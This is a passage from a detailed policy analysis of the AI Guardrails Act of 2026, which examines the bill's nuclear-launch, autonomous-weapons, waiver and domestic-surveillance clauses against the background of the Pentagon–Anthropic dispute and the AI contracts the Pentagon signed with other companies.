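Warren's most basic complaint was that nobody could assess OpenAI's safeguards without the full contract, which neither side had released. She asked Altman how much OpenAI's cleared staff could see inside classified systems, where the military tightly restricts access to information. She also asked whether those staff had to approve a sensitive use beforehand or might learn of it only afterward, and whether OpenAI would cut off the Pentagon if it crossed a red line. She wanted answers by 6 April. Warren wrote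 to Hegseth again on 6 July, saying the Pentagon still had not given Congress any meaningful detail.

Some of the contract papers came out in September, after The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might answer several of Warren's questions. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. That supports OpenAI's claim that its staff would be present, but their listed job is to help the government install and use the system, not to police it.

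OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains all three red lines, including "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The only weapons clause OpenAI has published is conditional, so either the unpublished text is stricter or OpenAI is overstating what the clause prohibits.

### The other developers

In February, before the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified systems. Google signed a deal for classified work on 27 April, while some of its researchers were protesting against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

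Google's contract also reportedly says its system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and critics told Axios that commitments of this kind were not legally binding. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it controls its own safety settings and filters.

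On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) lists seven companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. The South China Morning Post also names Oracle. Some, including Amazon and Microsoft, were providing cloud infrastructure rather than AI models. Warren asked in July whether all eight had signed the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

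The papers The Intercept obtained do not settle this. The Google and xAI papers contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil by 31 August. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun over putting Claude on the same platform.

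So most of the leading American developers had accepted the principle in Hegseth's January memorandum, whatever extra terms they had negotiated. Warren noted in her July letter that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore doesn't rule them out either, but it would if Congress passed a law prohibiting them.

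## How Slotkin presented the bill, and its nuclear clause

Slotkin called for legislation before the Pentagon had carried out any of its threats against Anthropic. On 26 February 2026, the day Amodei published his refusal, the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing for nominees to Pentagon posts. Slotkin, a committee member who once worked in the Pentagon's policy office, told the nominees about an unnamed "AI company" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). She said the company would not let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of American citizens, or to develop weapons that could kill without a person in the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). She said Hegseth had refused both conditions.

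Slotkin blamed Congress more than the Pentagon for the lack of rules. She told the nominees there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI, and "that's on us on a bipartisan basis". She asked the committee to "deal with this in the NDAA", and introduced her own bill 19 days later. The best evidence that the bill grew out of the dispute is that she made this request while describing Anthropic's two limits. She could not have been reacting to the designation, which Hegseth announced the day after her request.

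She then questioned Ditlevson, the nominee for the Pentagon's top homeland defense job, who had served as the office's second-in-command. She asked whether the office ran any programs for mass surveillance of Americans. Ditlevson replied, "To my knowledge, Senator, not within that assistant secretaryship", and added that the office focused on writing policy. The answer did not cover the agencies that collect or buy data, such as the National Security Agency.

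Slotkin also asked Ditlevson to confirm that the Pentagon could not legally surveil Americans for their views. He said he was not "intimately familiar" with the exact wording of the statutes and would defer to the department's lawyers. Slotkin replied that the law prohibited such surveillance, citing executive orders, the National Security Act of 1947 and the post-Watergate reforms, and told him to "get to know the law really quickly".

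When Slotkin complained of having no law and then listed several, she probably meant that Congress had limited some kinds of surveillance but had not addressed what AI adds to them. She then immediately asked whether any credible threat could justify sending the National Guard to polling places. Her concern about surveillance seems to have been part of a broader worry about the administration using the military at home, which she had reason to hold even without Anthropic's objections.

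### What the bill contains

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) is short. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that has no legal force, to the effect that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces while keeping its use secure and reliable. Slotkin took this almost word for word from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. She then proposed to prohibit the Pentagon from using AI in three ways:

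- for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon";
- for monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people or groups in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis";
- for using lethal force with autonomous weapon systems "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The secretary of defense could waive only the prohibition on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time. Slotkin defined only one term, artificial intelligence, using the definition in a 2020 law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. The bill would therefore apply to much more than language models like Claude, including software that picks out vehicles in drone footage.

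Slotkin introduced the bill alone. AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, lists no cosponsors, and the trade publication MeriTalk found no matching bill in the House. The Senate sent Slotkin's bill to the Armed Services Committee, which later put a version of it into its draft of the NDAA.

Two of the bill's three prohibitions correspond to the uses Anthropic ruled out, and the Pentagon had already said during the dispute that it wanted to do neither. In early April, President Trump told Time that a human would always make lethal decisions. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said (Good Morning America, 2026).

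If all of this was true, the Pentagon would have given up little under the bill. At the February hearing, Slotkin had asked why Hegseth would not say "no problem" to a ban on mass surveillance. His department's complaint about a company dictating terms does not apply to a law passed by Congress. A better objection is that a badly worded law might prohibit things nobody meant to ban, but whether this one would depends on the details of each clause.

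### Whether the bill answered the dispute

The press mostly presented the bill as a response to the treatment of Anthropic. The Hill's *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) called it "the latest pushback from Democrats" and said it appeared to touch on the assurances Anthropic had sought. Other senators were also working on the problem. A week earlier, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) had reported that Senator Adam Schiff of California was drafting safeguards on the same two subjects. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said he was working with colleagues on "how do we address this issue within Anthropic" in the next defense bill, according to Government Executive's *Senator eyes updating NDAA with AI use guidance* (2026).

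Slotkin's office did not name Anthropic in either its press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), or its one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act*. In the press release, Slotkin said that Congress was "behind" in setting limits on AI and that the United States "must win the AI race against China". The summary opens with a call for the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". By this time the military was also using Claude in a war with Iran, so Congress had a reason, independent of one company's contract, to think about military AI.

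The absence of Anthropic's name is fairly weak evidence that Slotkin had something other than the dispute in mind. A bill that regulates the Pentagon doesn't need to name one of its suppliers. A press release might have named Anthropic, and *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), from Senator Coons's office, had named the company and both of its limits on the day of the designation. But Slotkin's press release directed readers to a clip of the February hearing, where she had described the dispute in detail. She may have left the name out to attract Republicans, some of whom disliked how the administration had treated Anthropic but might not have wanted to vote for what looked like Anthropic's bill. Quoting Trump's AI plan in the opening lines would have served the same purpose.

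Slotkin spoke about Anthropic directly in Schneider's *Sen. Slotkin* (2026), an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk published on 12 June. She said the debate with the company had brought up the point that there should not be "any one Secretary of Defense or any one company deciding the rules" for AI in the kill chain. "That should be legislated," she said, because otherwise somebody could make the rules "too onerous or too lax".

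Here Slotkin clearly acknowledged that the dispute shaped her thinking, although she was speaking three months after she introduced the bill and may have given a neater account of her reasons than she had at the time. She also differed somewhat from Anthropic. She agreed with the Pentagon that a company should not set the rules, and with Anthropic that Hegseth should not set them alone. Her worry about rules that are "too onerous" would apply to an overcautious supplier as much as to a future secretary of defense.

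Slotkin's bill also would not have cancelled Anthropic's designation or stopped the Pentagon from punishing another company in the same way. Its limits would have applied regardless of what the supplier wanted. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped federal agencies from "retaliating" against developers who limit how customers use their technology. It failed on a party-line vote in March.

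Slotkin's press release made the bill sound closer to Anthropic's limits than it was. Her office wrote that the bill would stop the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization" and from using AI for "domestic mass surveillance", and The Hill described the bill in nearly the same words. Neither phrase is in the bill, which requires "appropriate levels" of judgment and has no clause limited to "mass" surveillance.

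Slotkin's office also gave a different reason from Amodei's for keeping people in charge. Amodei had opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI is unreliable. According to the office's one-page summary, some decisions are too risky and consequential for machines and must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", so better engineering would not remove the objection. Slotkin did not apply this principle consistently. To waive the bill's limits for an autonomous weapon, the secretary must show, among other things, that it makes no more errors than trained people would, which is much closer to Amodei's reasoning. She applied the principle more fully to nuclear weapons, for which the bill allows no waiver.

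### The ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons

Neither of Anthropic's limits mentioned nuclear weapons. The limit on fully autonomous weapons would presumably have kept Claude from choosing targets and launching missiles by itself. But it probably would not have applied if the president had ordered a launch and officers had used Claude to help carry it out, because humans would still have been in the loop. Slotkin's clause would prohibit this use too.

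According to a press release from Slotkin's office, the bill leaves any launch decision "solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines", but the nuclear clause covers "the execution of launching or detonating" a weapon and does not mention who decides.

The two differ because a launch involves several steps. Satellites and radars may first warn of an attack. Officers assess the warning and advise the president, who decides how to respond. The military then transmits and authenticates the order, and crews launch the missiles. "Execution" most naturally means the steps after the president's decision.

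Read literally, Slotkin's clause would not prohibit a future president from letting an AI system decide when to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. Human crews would launch on the system's order, so people would still be executing the launch. Her press release promised to prevent exactly this. A government lawyer could argue that the clause does apply because giving the order is part of executing a launch, and a court might well agree. Adding the words "or the decision to launch" would have settled the matter.

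In the opposite case, the president decides to launch and an AI system carries out the launch sequence. This would be consistent with the press release, since the commander in chief made the decision, but the clause appears to forbid it. The text is therefore stricter than the press release about how an order is carried out and possibly looser about who gives it. Neither case is likely soon. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons under long-standing American practice, though the bill does not make that practice law.

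Slotkin also claimed in the press release that the safeguards would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", from development and testing onward. The bill's text does not support this for nuclear weapons. The nuclear clause prohibits a use of AI, so it would not obviously stop the Pentagon from building and testing an AI launch system that it never put into operation. The bill's detailed provisions on testing and monitoring apply only to autonomous weapons for which the secretary has issued a waiver.

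The more realistic danger may come earlier, if an early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack and leaves the president only minutes to respond. The president would still order the launch and crews would still carry it out, but they would be acting on a machine's error. Neither the clause nor the press release addresses this. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon under President Biden went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Leaving warning systems out of the clause may have been sensible, since AI could also help officers recognize a false alarm.

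### Earlier attempts to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons

The idea behind the nuclear clause predates the dispute. In spring 2023, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, proposed the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the Senate and a companion bill in the House. Their bill would have barred federal agencies from funding the use of an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, unless the system was under "meaningful human control". They defined this as human control over which targets the system selects and engages, and over the time, place and manner of its use.

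Markey and Lieu's proposal covered the choice of targets, while Slotkin's clause would let an AI system draw up the target list for a nuclear strike as long as it had no part in carrying out the launch. Her clause is stricter about the launch itself. It applies to all AI, not only autonomous weapons, and bars AI from taking part even under human control, which Markey and Lieu would have allowed. Unlike Slotkin's bill, Markey and Lieu's proposal also stated, as the sense of Congress, that AI should not make any decision to launch.

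The House version attracted 21 Democrats and five Republicans, according to LegiScan (2023), but it went to committee and did not become law. ProPublica (2023) lists no action on the Senate version after its referral to the Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023. Fox News (2023) reported that Markey also offered the proposal as an amendment to that year's NDAA.

Congress did pass something similar in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of these safeguards is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons, which means that people must take deliberate steps to carry out the president's decision. Slotkin may have taken the word "execution"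 from this section, where it clearly refers to carrying out a decision the president has already made.

In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, which helped develop the provision, called it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control. That slightly overstates its novelty given the 2022 review, but Congress had at least put the principle of human control into a statute. Encode also noted that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Biden and the Chinese government had both endorsed human control, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024).

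So Slotkin overstated things somewhat when she told the nominees that there was "really no law", and again in June, when her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) said that her act would set limits on the Pentagon's use of AI "for the first time". On nuclear weapons, her bill mostly added legal force. Section 1638 is a statement of policy about what "should not" happen, and an official who ignored it would arguably be departing from a goal rather than breaking a rule. Under Slotkin's bill, the Pentagon "is prohibited" from using AI to execute a launch. But section 1638 is broader in one way, because it also protects the process of checking that an order really came from the country's leaders.

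A flat ban probably also had a better chance of passing on nuclear weapons than on the other two subjects. When Schneider interviewed Slotkin in June, he remarked that the consensus against AI starting a nuclear war was "pretty easy to see". That month Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the same committee, introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to "target or launch" nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026). The bill would restore the restriction on targeting that Markey and Lieu had proposed and Slotkin had left out.

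## The bill's clause on autonomous weapons

Unlike Slotkin's nuclear clause, which is a flat ban, her clause on autonomous weapons would still let the Pentagon use them to kill people if humans exercised enough judgment and supervision. The bill mostly leaves it to the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is enough. The secretary of defense could also waive the requirement for a year at a time.

### Judgment and supervision

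The bill's text, as published by the Senate, would bar the Pentagon from using AI when autonomous weapons employ lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Slotkin took most of this phrase from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's wording does not require a human in the loop. But Slotkin changed the directive's standard in two ways.

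The directive requires the Pentagon to design weapons that allow people to exercise judgment, while the bill would apply to how the military uses them. Suppose a drone lets its operator watch each attack and call it off, but a unit sends out fifty with nobody at the screens. The design might well meet the directive's central standard. Another part of the directive would still require the unit to use the drones "with appropriate care", but under the bill the unit might also be breaking a statute.

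Slotkin also added the word "supervision". The Department of Defense uses a related term, "operator-supervised", for a weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. If "supervision" has the same meaning in the bill, a commander could not release a weapon to hunt vehicles in an empty desert for an hour unless somebody kept a working link to it. This would be a serious restriction, because one expected advantage of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where the enemy has jammed or cut communications. But "appropriate levels of" probably applies to supervision as well as judgment. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that careful planning beforehand is an appropriate level of supervision where no link can survive.

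Senator Elissa Slotkin's office described this clause in more than one way. In its press release, the office promised that humans would authorize "when and how" autonomous weapons are fired, which sounds like a person approving each attack. In its one-page summary, it described humans as "dictating the left and right parameters" of lethal force. A commander who sets the area, time limit and kinds of target has arguably done that, even if the weapon then chooses its own targets. The summary is closer to what the bill would require.

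Several governments had already called for stricter wording at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a session that ended on 6 March, eleven days before Slotkin introduced her bill. They wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). "Control" is harder to satisfy than "supervision", since a person can supervise a machine without directing it, but "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the word Slotkin chose.

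### Which weapons the clause covers

The bill does not define "autonomous weapon system," and people disagree about what the term means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this disagreement as a critical gap that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed. Governments have not agreed on a definition in international talks either.

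The directive, which the bill names in its next sentence, is the obvious source for a definition. But its definitions are explicitly "for the purpose of this directive", so a lawyer could argue for a narrower meaning. For example, some people call a weapon autonomous only if nobody can watch and halt it. On that definition, the clause would not cover a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches and can halt it. The gun would probably comply with the ban on unsupervised killing anyway, but the bill's requirement to follow the directive would not apply to it.

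A larger omission is AI that helps people choose targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the prohibitions in Slotkin's bill and similar ones do not cover most of the military AI likely to affect civilian harm in war, including these targeting tools. The US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, Palantir's targeting software. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

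That is roughly one target every three minutes, although many people presumably shared the work. If a person selected each target, the weapons were semi-autonomous and Slotkin's clause would not apply, no matter how little time that person had to check the software's suggestion. Anthropic's limit would not have applied either, because Amodei objected only to taking humans out of the loop entirely.

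### Would the date fix the 2023 directive?

The clause's second sentence requires "all other uses" of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09, "dated January 25, 2023". The date matters because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite the directive.

Naming the date would probably lock in that version. Courts have a rule of thumb for laws that refer to other laws, which the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Canon Aimed at International Organization Immunity* traces to a 1904 treatise. If Congress refers to a specific provision, as Slotkin's bill does, it adopts the provision as it stood at the time, unless it expressly indicates otherwise. If it refers to a general area of law, courts apply the law as it stands when the question comes up.

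Judges do not always treat this rule as decisive. When the U.S. Supreme Court relied on it in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), Justice Breyer objected in dissent that such rules could not settle whether a law refers to past or present law. But the phrase at issue in that case, "same as", was much vaguer than a date. The rule was also written for references to statutes, not to a department's internal policy, though Slotkin probably would not have included the date if she wanted the Pentagon to be free to change the text.

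Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* required reports on waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". Slotkin's bill omits that phrase, which would cover a later replacement of the directive.

The effect of holding the Pentagon to the 2023 version depends on what "all other uses" covers. The phrase more likely covers everything the first sentence does not forbid, including lethal attacks with an appropriate level of human judgment. It could instead cover only uses that do not involve lethal force, such as jamming or navigation, but then the bill would write the directive's testing rules into law for jammers and not for weapons that kill. On the broader reading, the Pentagon could not drop the two senior reviews or loosen the testing requirements for lethal autonomous weapons without a new act of Congress, whatever its new directive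 contained.

But the Pentagon would keep some flexibility. The bill would preserve all of the 2023 directive, including the directive's own waiver of the senior reviews. The directive also relies on other documents that the Pentagon could revise, such as the department's responsible AI strategy. The ban itself does not mention the directive. If the Pentagon adopted a looser view of how much human judgment is "appropriate", the bill would not clearly rule that out.

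### The waiver

The secretary could waive the ban for a particular weapon system for up to a year and then renew the waiver for up to another year. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. The secretary would have to decide personally, without delegating, and certify two things in writing to the congressional defense committees:

- Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver.
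- The system is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing an equivalent job under equivalent conditions, going by the operators' documented error rate.

The secretary would then have five days to notify Congress. Notice would be due after a waiver for a weapon's formal development, after a waiver for fielding it, and after any change that makes its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings substantially different from what an earlier waiver covered. The notice would be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex, and would have to include:

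- the certification, the reasons for the waiver and how long the secretary expects it to last;
- a description of the weapon, and when and where the military means to use it;
- assessments of its performance and reliability under realistic conditions, with test results showing that it meets the error-rate standard;
- the training, doctrine and tactics that go with it;
- measures to reduce unintended attacks, procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and plans for monitoring it after deployment.

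Congress already receives some of this information. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for fiscal year 2025 added a yearly report, through 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act added the notices about waivers and required the yearly reports to cover legal reviews. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than first expected, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly report. Slotkin's one-year limit would largely solve this problem for waivers under her bill, because the secretary would have to certify the weapon again to keep using it.

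| | Directive 3000.09 and section 1061 | AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can grant a waiver | Deputy secretary of defense | Secretary of defense only |
| What the waiver sets aside | The senior reviews | The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment and supervision |
| Condition | "Urgent military need" | Extraordinary circumstances and the error-rate test |
| Time limit | None | One year, renewable |
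| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within five days, with those details plus safeguards and test results |

The waiver in Slotkin's bill would be much harder to get than the one in the Pentagon's directive, but it would also allow more. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior reviews for a weapon, but the basic policy on human judgment still applies. Under the bill, the secretary could approve a weapon that kills without an appropriate level of human judgment. The directive has no such exception, although the Pentagon could add one by rewriting it.

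The provision for waivers at the development stage is puzzling. The ban covers the use of lethal force, so developing a weapon would not seem to need a waiver. If it did, the secretary would have to send Congress results from realistic tests of an unfinished weapon. The directive is more practical because it requires officials to confirm only that test plans are in place before formal development. Slotkin probably copied the two stages from the directive without adjusting the evidence required at each.

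A more serious problem is that the secretary may never need a waiver. The bill requires one only if the level of human judgment or supervision is not "appropriate", and the Pentagon would normally be the first to decide whether it is. A secretary who wanted to use a new weapon could conclude that its commanders exercised appropriate judgment when they released it. The ban would then not apply, and the secretary would not have to pass the error-rate test or notify Congress. Few officials would want to request a waiver, because doing so would mean admitting to Congress in writing that human judgment over the weapon was inadequate.

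Just Security says Slotkin's bill goes further on testing than several other Senate proposals because it requires proof that a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people. That requirement applies only to weapons that receive a waiver. The article also says that, of the Senate bills it compared, only Slotkin's did not try to ensure that the people using military AI understand it. That is a fair description of the bill's own wording, but the 2023 directive requires operator training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. If "all other uses" has its broader meaning, Slotkin's bill would make those requirements law for autonomous weapons.

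### The error-rate test, with invented numbers

The Pentagon could apply the error-rate test strictly or loosely. In a hypothetical example, trained operators make 4 mistakes in every 1,000 engagements, and a new autonomous drone makes 3 in 1,000 Pentagon trials under the same conditions. The drone's raw error rate is 0.3%, compared with 0.4% for the operators, so it passes.

However, mistakes this rare are hard to measure with 1,000 trials, and the drone may have been lucky. Statisticians allow for luck by calculating an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest true error rate still compatible with the result. The one-sided 95% bound is the error rate at which a drone would make 3 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 trials only 5% of the time, which is about 7.7 mistakes in 1,000. At this level of confidence, the trials therefore cannot rule out that the drone makes nearly twice as many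 mistakes as the operators.

A drone whose true error rate is 6 mistakes in 1,000 would be 50% more error-prone than the operators. It would still pass on its raw rate if it made 4 or fewer mistakes in the trials, which would happen more than a quarter of the time.

The Pentagon could fix this by running more trials. It would need about 750 if the drone made no mistakes. (A drone with a true error rate of 4 in 1,000 has a 0.996^*n* chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake, which falls below 5% at 748 trials.) If the drone kept making 3 mistakes in every 1,000, the Pentagon would need roughly 11,000 trials before the upper bound fell below the operators' rate. That many live tests would be very expensive, so the Pentagon would presumably use simulations for most of them and have to show that the simulations were realistic.

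The bill does not set a confidence level or a minimum number of trials. It requires test results that "demonstrate" the "probability" of an error, which arguably means more than a raw count from one set of tests. But a secretary could reasonably defend either certifying the drone after 3 mistakes in 1,000 trials or insisting on 11,000 trials.

The comparison with people could also allow weapons that often make mistakes. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A weapon with those results would clearly fail the test. But the analysts were wrong about one time in six, so if operators did no better, a weapon that was wrong about as often could pass.

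The bill also treats all errors alike. Missing a tank and destroying a bus would each count as one result "inconsistent with commander intent", so a weapon could make fewer errors than people while killing more civilians. The Pentagon could count errors that harm civilians separately, but the bill does not require it to.

### How the waiver compares with Anthropic's limit

The error-rate test resembles Anthropic's main argument about weapons. Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons once AI was reliable enough, and the bill would allow a waiver only for a system at least as reliable as trained people.

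But Anthropic would have decided for itself when Claude was ready, which partly explains the anger of Emil Michael, who accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Under the bill, the secretary would decide and the developer would have no formal say. That answers Michael's objection, but it leaves the decision with the person who wants to use the weapon. The bill does not require anyone outside the Pentagon to check the tests. Hegseth had already written that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", so he might well have accepted evidence that Anthropic would have rejected.

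The error-rate test only partly addresses Amodei's second objection, that nobody could rely on autonomous weapons to show the judgment of trained troops. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy trucks on a road, and the people in one truck get out with their hands up. A soldier might hold fire. A drone that destroyed the truck would be following its instructions, and the Pentagon would count this as an error only if its testers had included surrender in the trials.

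Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026), published two weeks before the bill, argues that the law of war does not explicitly ban autonomous weapons but assumes that people will weigh the military value of an attack against the harm to civilians. If nobody does this "at the moment force is applied", it argues, obeying the law becomes extremely difficult. Slotkin's clause would not require a human to make that assessment at the moment of attack, even without a waiver. But to get a waiver, the secretary would have to describe how operators could switch the weapon off and how the military would monitor it. These may be among the guardrails that Amodei wrote "don't exist today".

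Anthropic's limit was therefore stricter in the central case, a weapon that chose and attacked targets with no human oversight. Anthropic would have refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to run such a weapon. Under the bill, the Pentagon could go ahead if it decided that the commander's judgment beforehand was appropriate, or if it got a waiver.

### Critics who want a stricter clause

Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole "that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the directive's version of the standard has also lacked a clear definition.

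González is right that the Pentagon could use the word to avoid most of the clause. But "meaningless" is too strong if the bill also makes the 2023 testing and review rules law. The government's case for a flexible standard is plausible, since a gun defending a ship from missiles must fire within seconds, while a drone searching for a parked truck may have hours. Still, Slotkin could have set a minimum, such as requiring that a person always be able to stop an attack, and let the Pentagon decide what else was appropriate.

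González also asked what would happen to people who broke the law, and the bill includes no penalties for them. Members of the armed forces can face discipline for disobeying lawful orders and regulations, so a violation might still be punished. But the person most likely to interpret the clause too loosely is the secretary of defense, and Congress can do little to discipline a secretary other than impeach them or withhold money.

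John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, criticized the waiver. He told Responsible Statecraft that waivers are common in national security bills, but that he would prefer Congress to vote before the military uses weapons that could kill civilians with almost no human involvement. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require the secretary to ask Congress for a joint resolution before using a fully autonomous weapon. Under Slotkin's bill, members of Congress might first learn of a waiver five days after the secretary had issued it. If they objected, they would have to pass a new law, probably over the president's veto. A prior vote would instead require the Pentagon to persuade Congress, which might act too slowly in an emergency.

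Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the exceptions in both bills were "very strict", because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation. He conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". His argument applies better to the waiver than to the ban, because a secretary who considers the level of judgment appropriate does not have to explain anything.

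Slotkin presented the bill's moderation as a strength, describing its limits as "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". She expected the Senate committee to include her text in its draft defense bill, and told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that this showed bipartisan agreement. A stricter clause might have lost Republican votes and failed to pass. But some of the agreement may have come from senators who thought the wording would change little.

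### Is the clause redundant or a handicap?

The Pentagon said it already followed the limits in the bill, according to The Independent's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. The article quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who denied in February, before Slotkin introduced the bill, that the department wanted autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Slotkin borrowed her standard from the Pentagon's own policy, which raises the question of what the clause would add.

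The Pentagon can change its own policy. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June about the planned rewrite of the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He said the 2023 version includes procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be shut off and resist enemy tampering. He warned that a significantly weaker version would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a separate proposal by Senator Kelly to put the directive into law as a way to "effectively override" the rewrite. Slotkin's bill cites the directive by date, which would have a similar effect on the testing and review rules. It would protect the standard of human judgment less, because the Pentagon could reinterpret "appropriate" without changing the directive's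 text.

The opposite worry is that the clause would hold the military back. American officials have said that the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a March 2018 white paper, the government argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If that is right, requiring more human involvement could sometimes lead to more deaths, including among civilians. Writing the 2023 rules into law could also leave the Pentagon with outdated testing procedures.

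The waiver partly addresses this worry because a major war would surely count as an extraordinary circumstance. Congress would not have to approve the waiver first, so a secretary could act quickly in a crisis if the weapon had already passed its tests. If it had not, a sudden emergency alone would not justify a waiver, whereas the directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior reviews for urgent need alone.

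The error-rate test may be easiest to pass for the weapons the military most needs to be autonomous. Against a swarm of incoming drones, human operators might miss so many that a fairly unreliable machine could match them. The test would be much harder to pass for a weapon meant to replace a pilot who has time to look carefully at a target before firing.

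## The bill's clause on monitoring people in the United States

The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, but not its limits on surveillance. In the text published by the U.S. Senate, the first of the two sentences in Slotkin's surveillance clause would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people or groups in the United States unless it has "an individualized, articulable legal basis". The prohibition would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used".

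The second sentence has no such exception. The Pentagon may "in no event" use AI "solely for the purpose of" monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and peaceful protest, or the lawful exercise of other rights.

### What the clause covers

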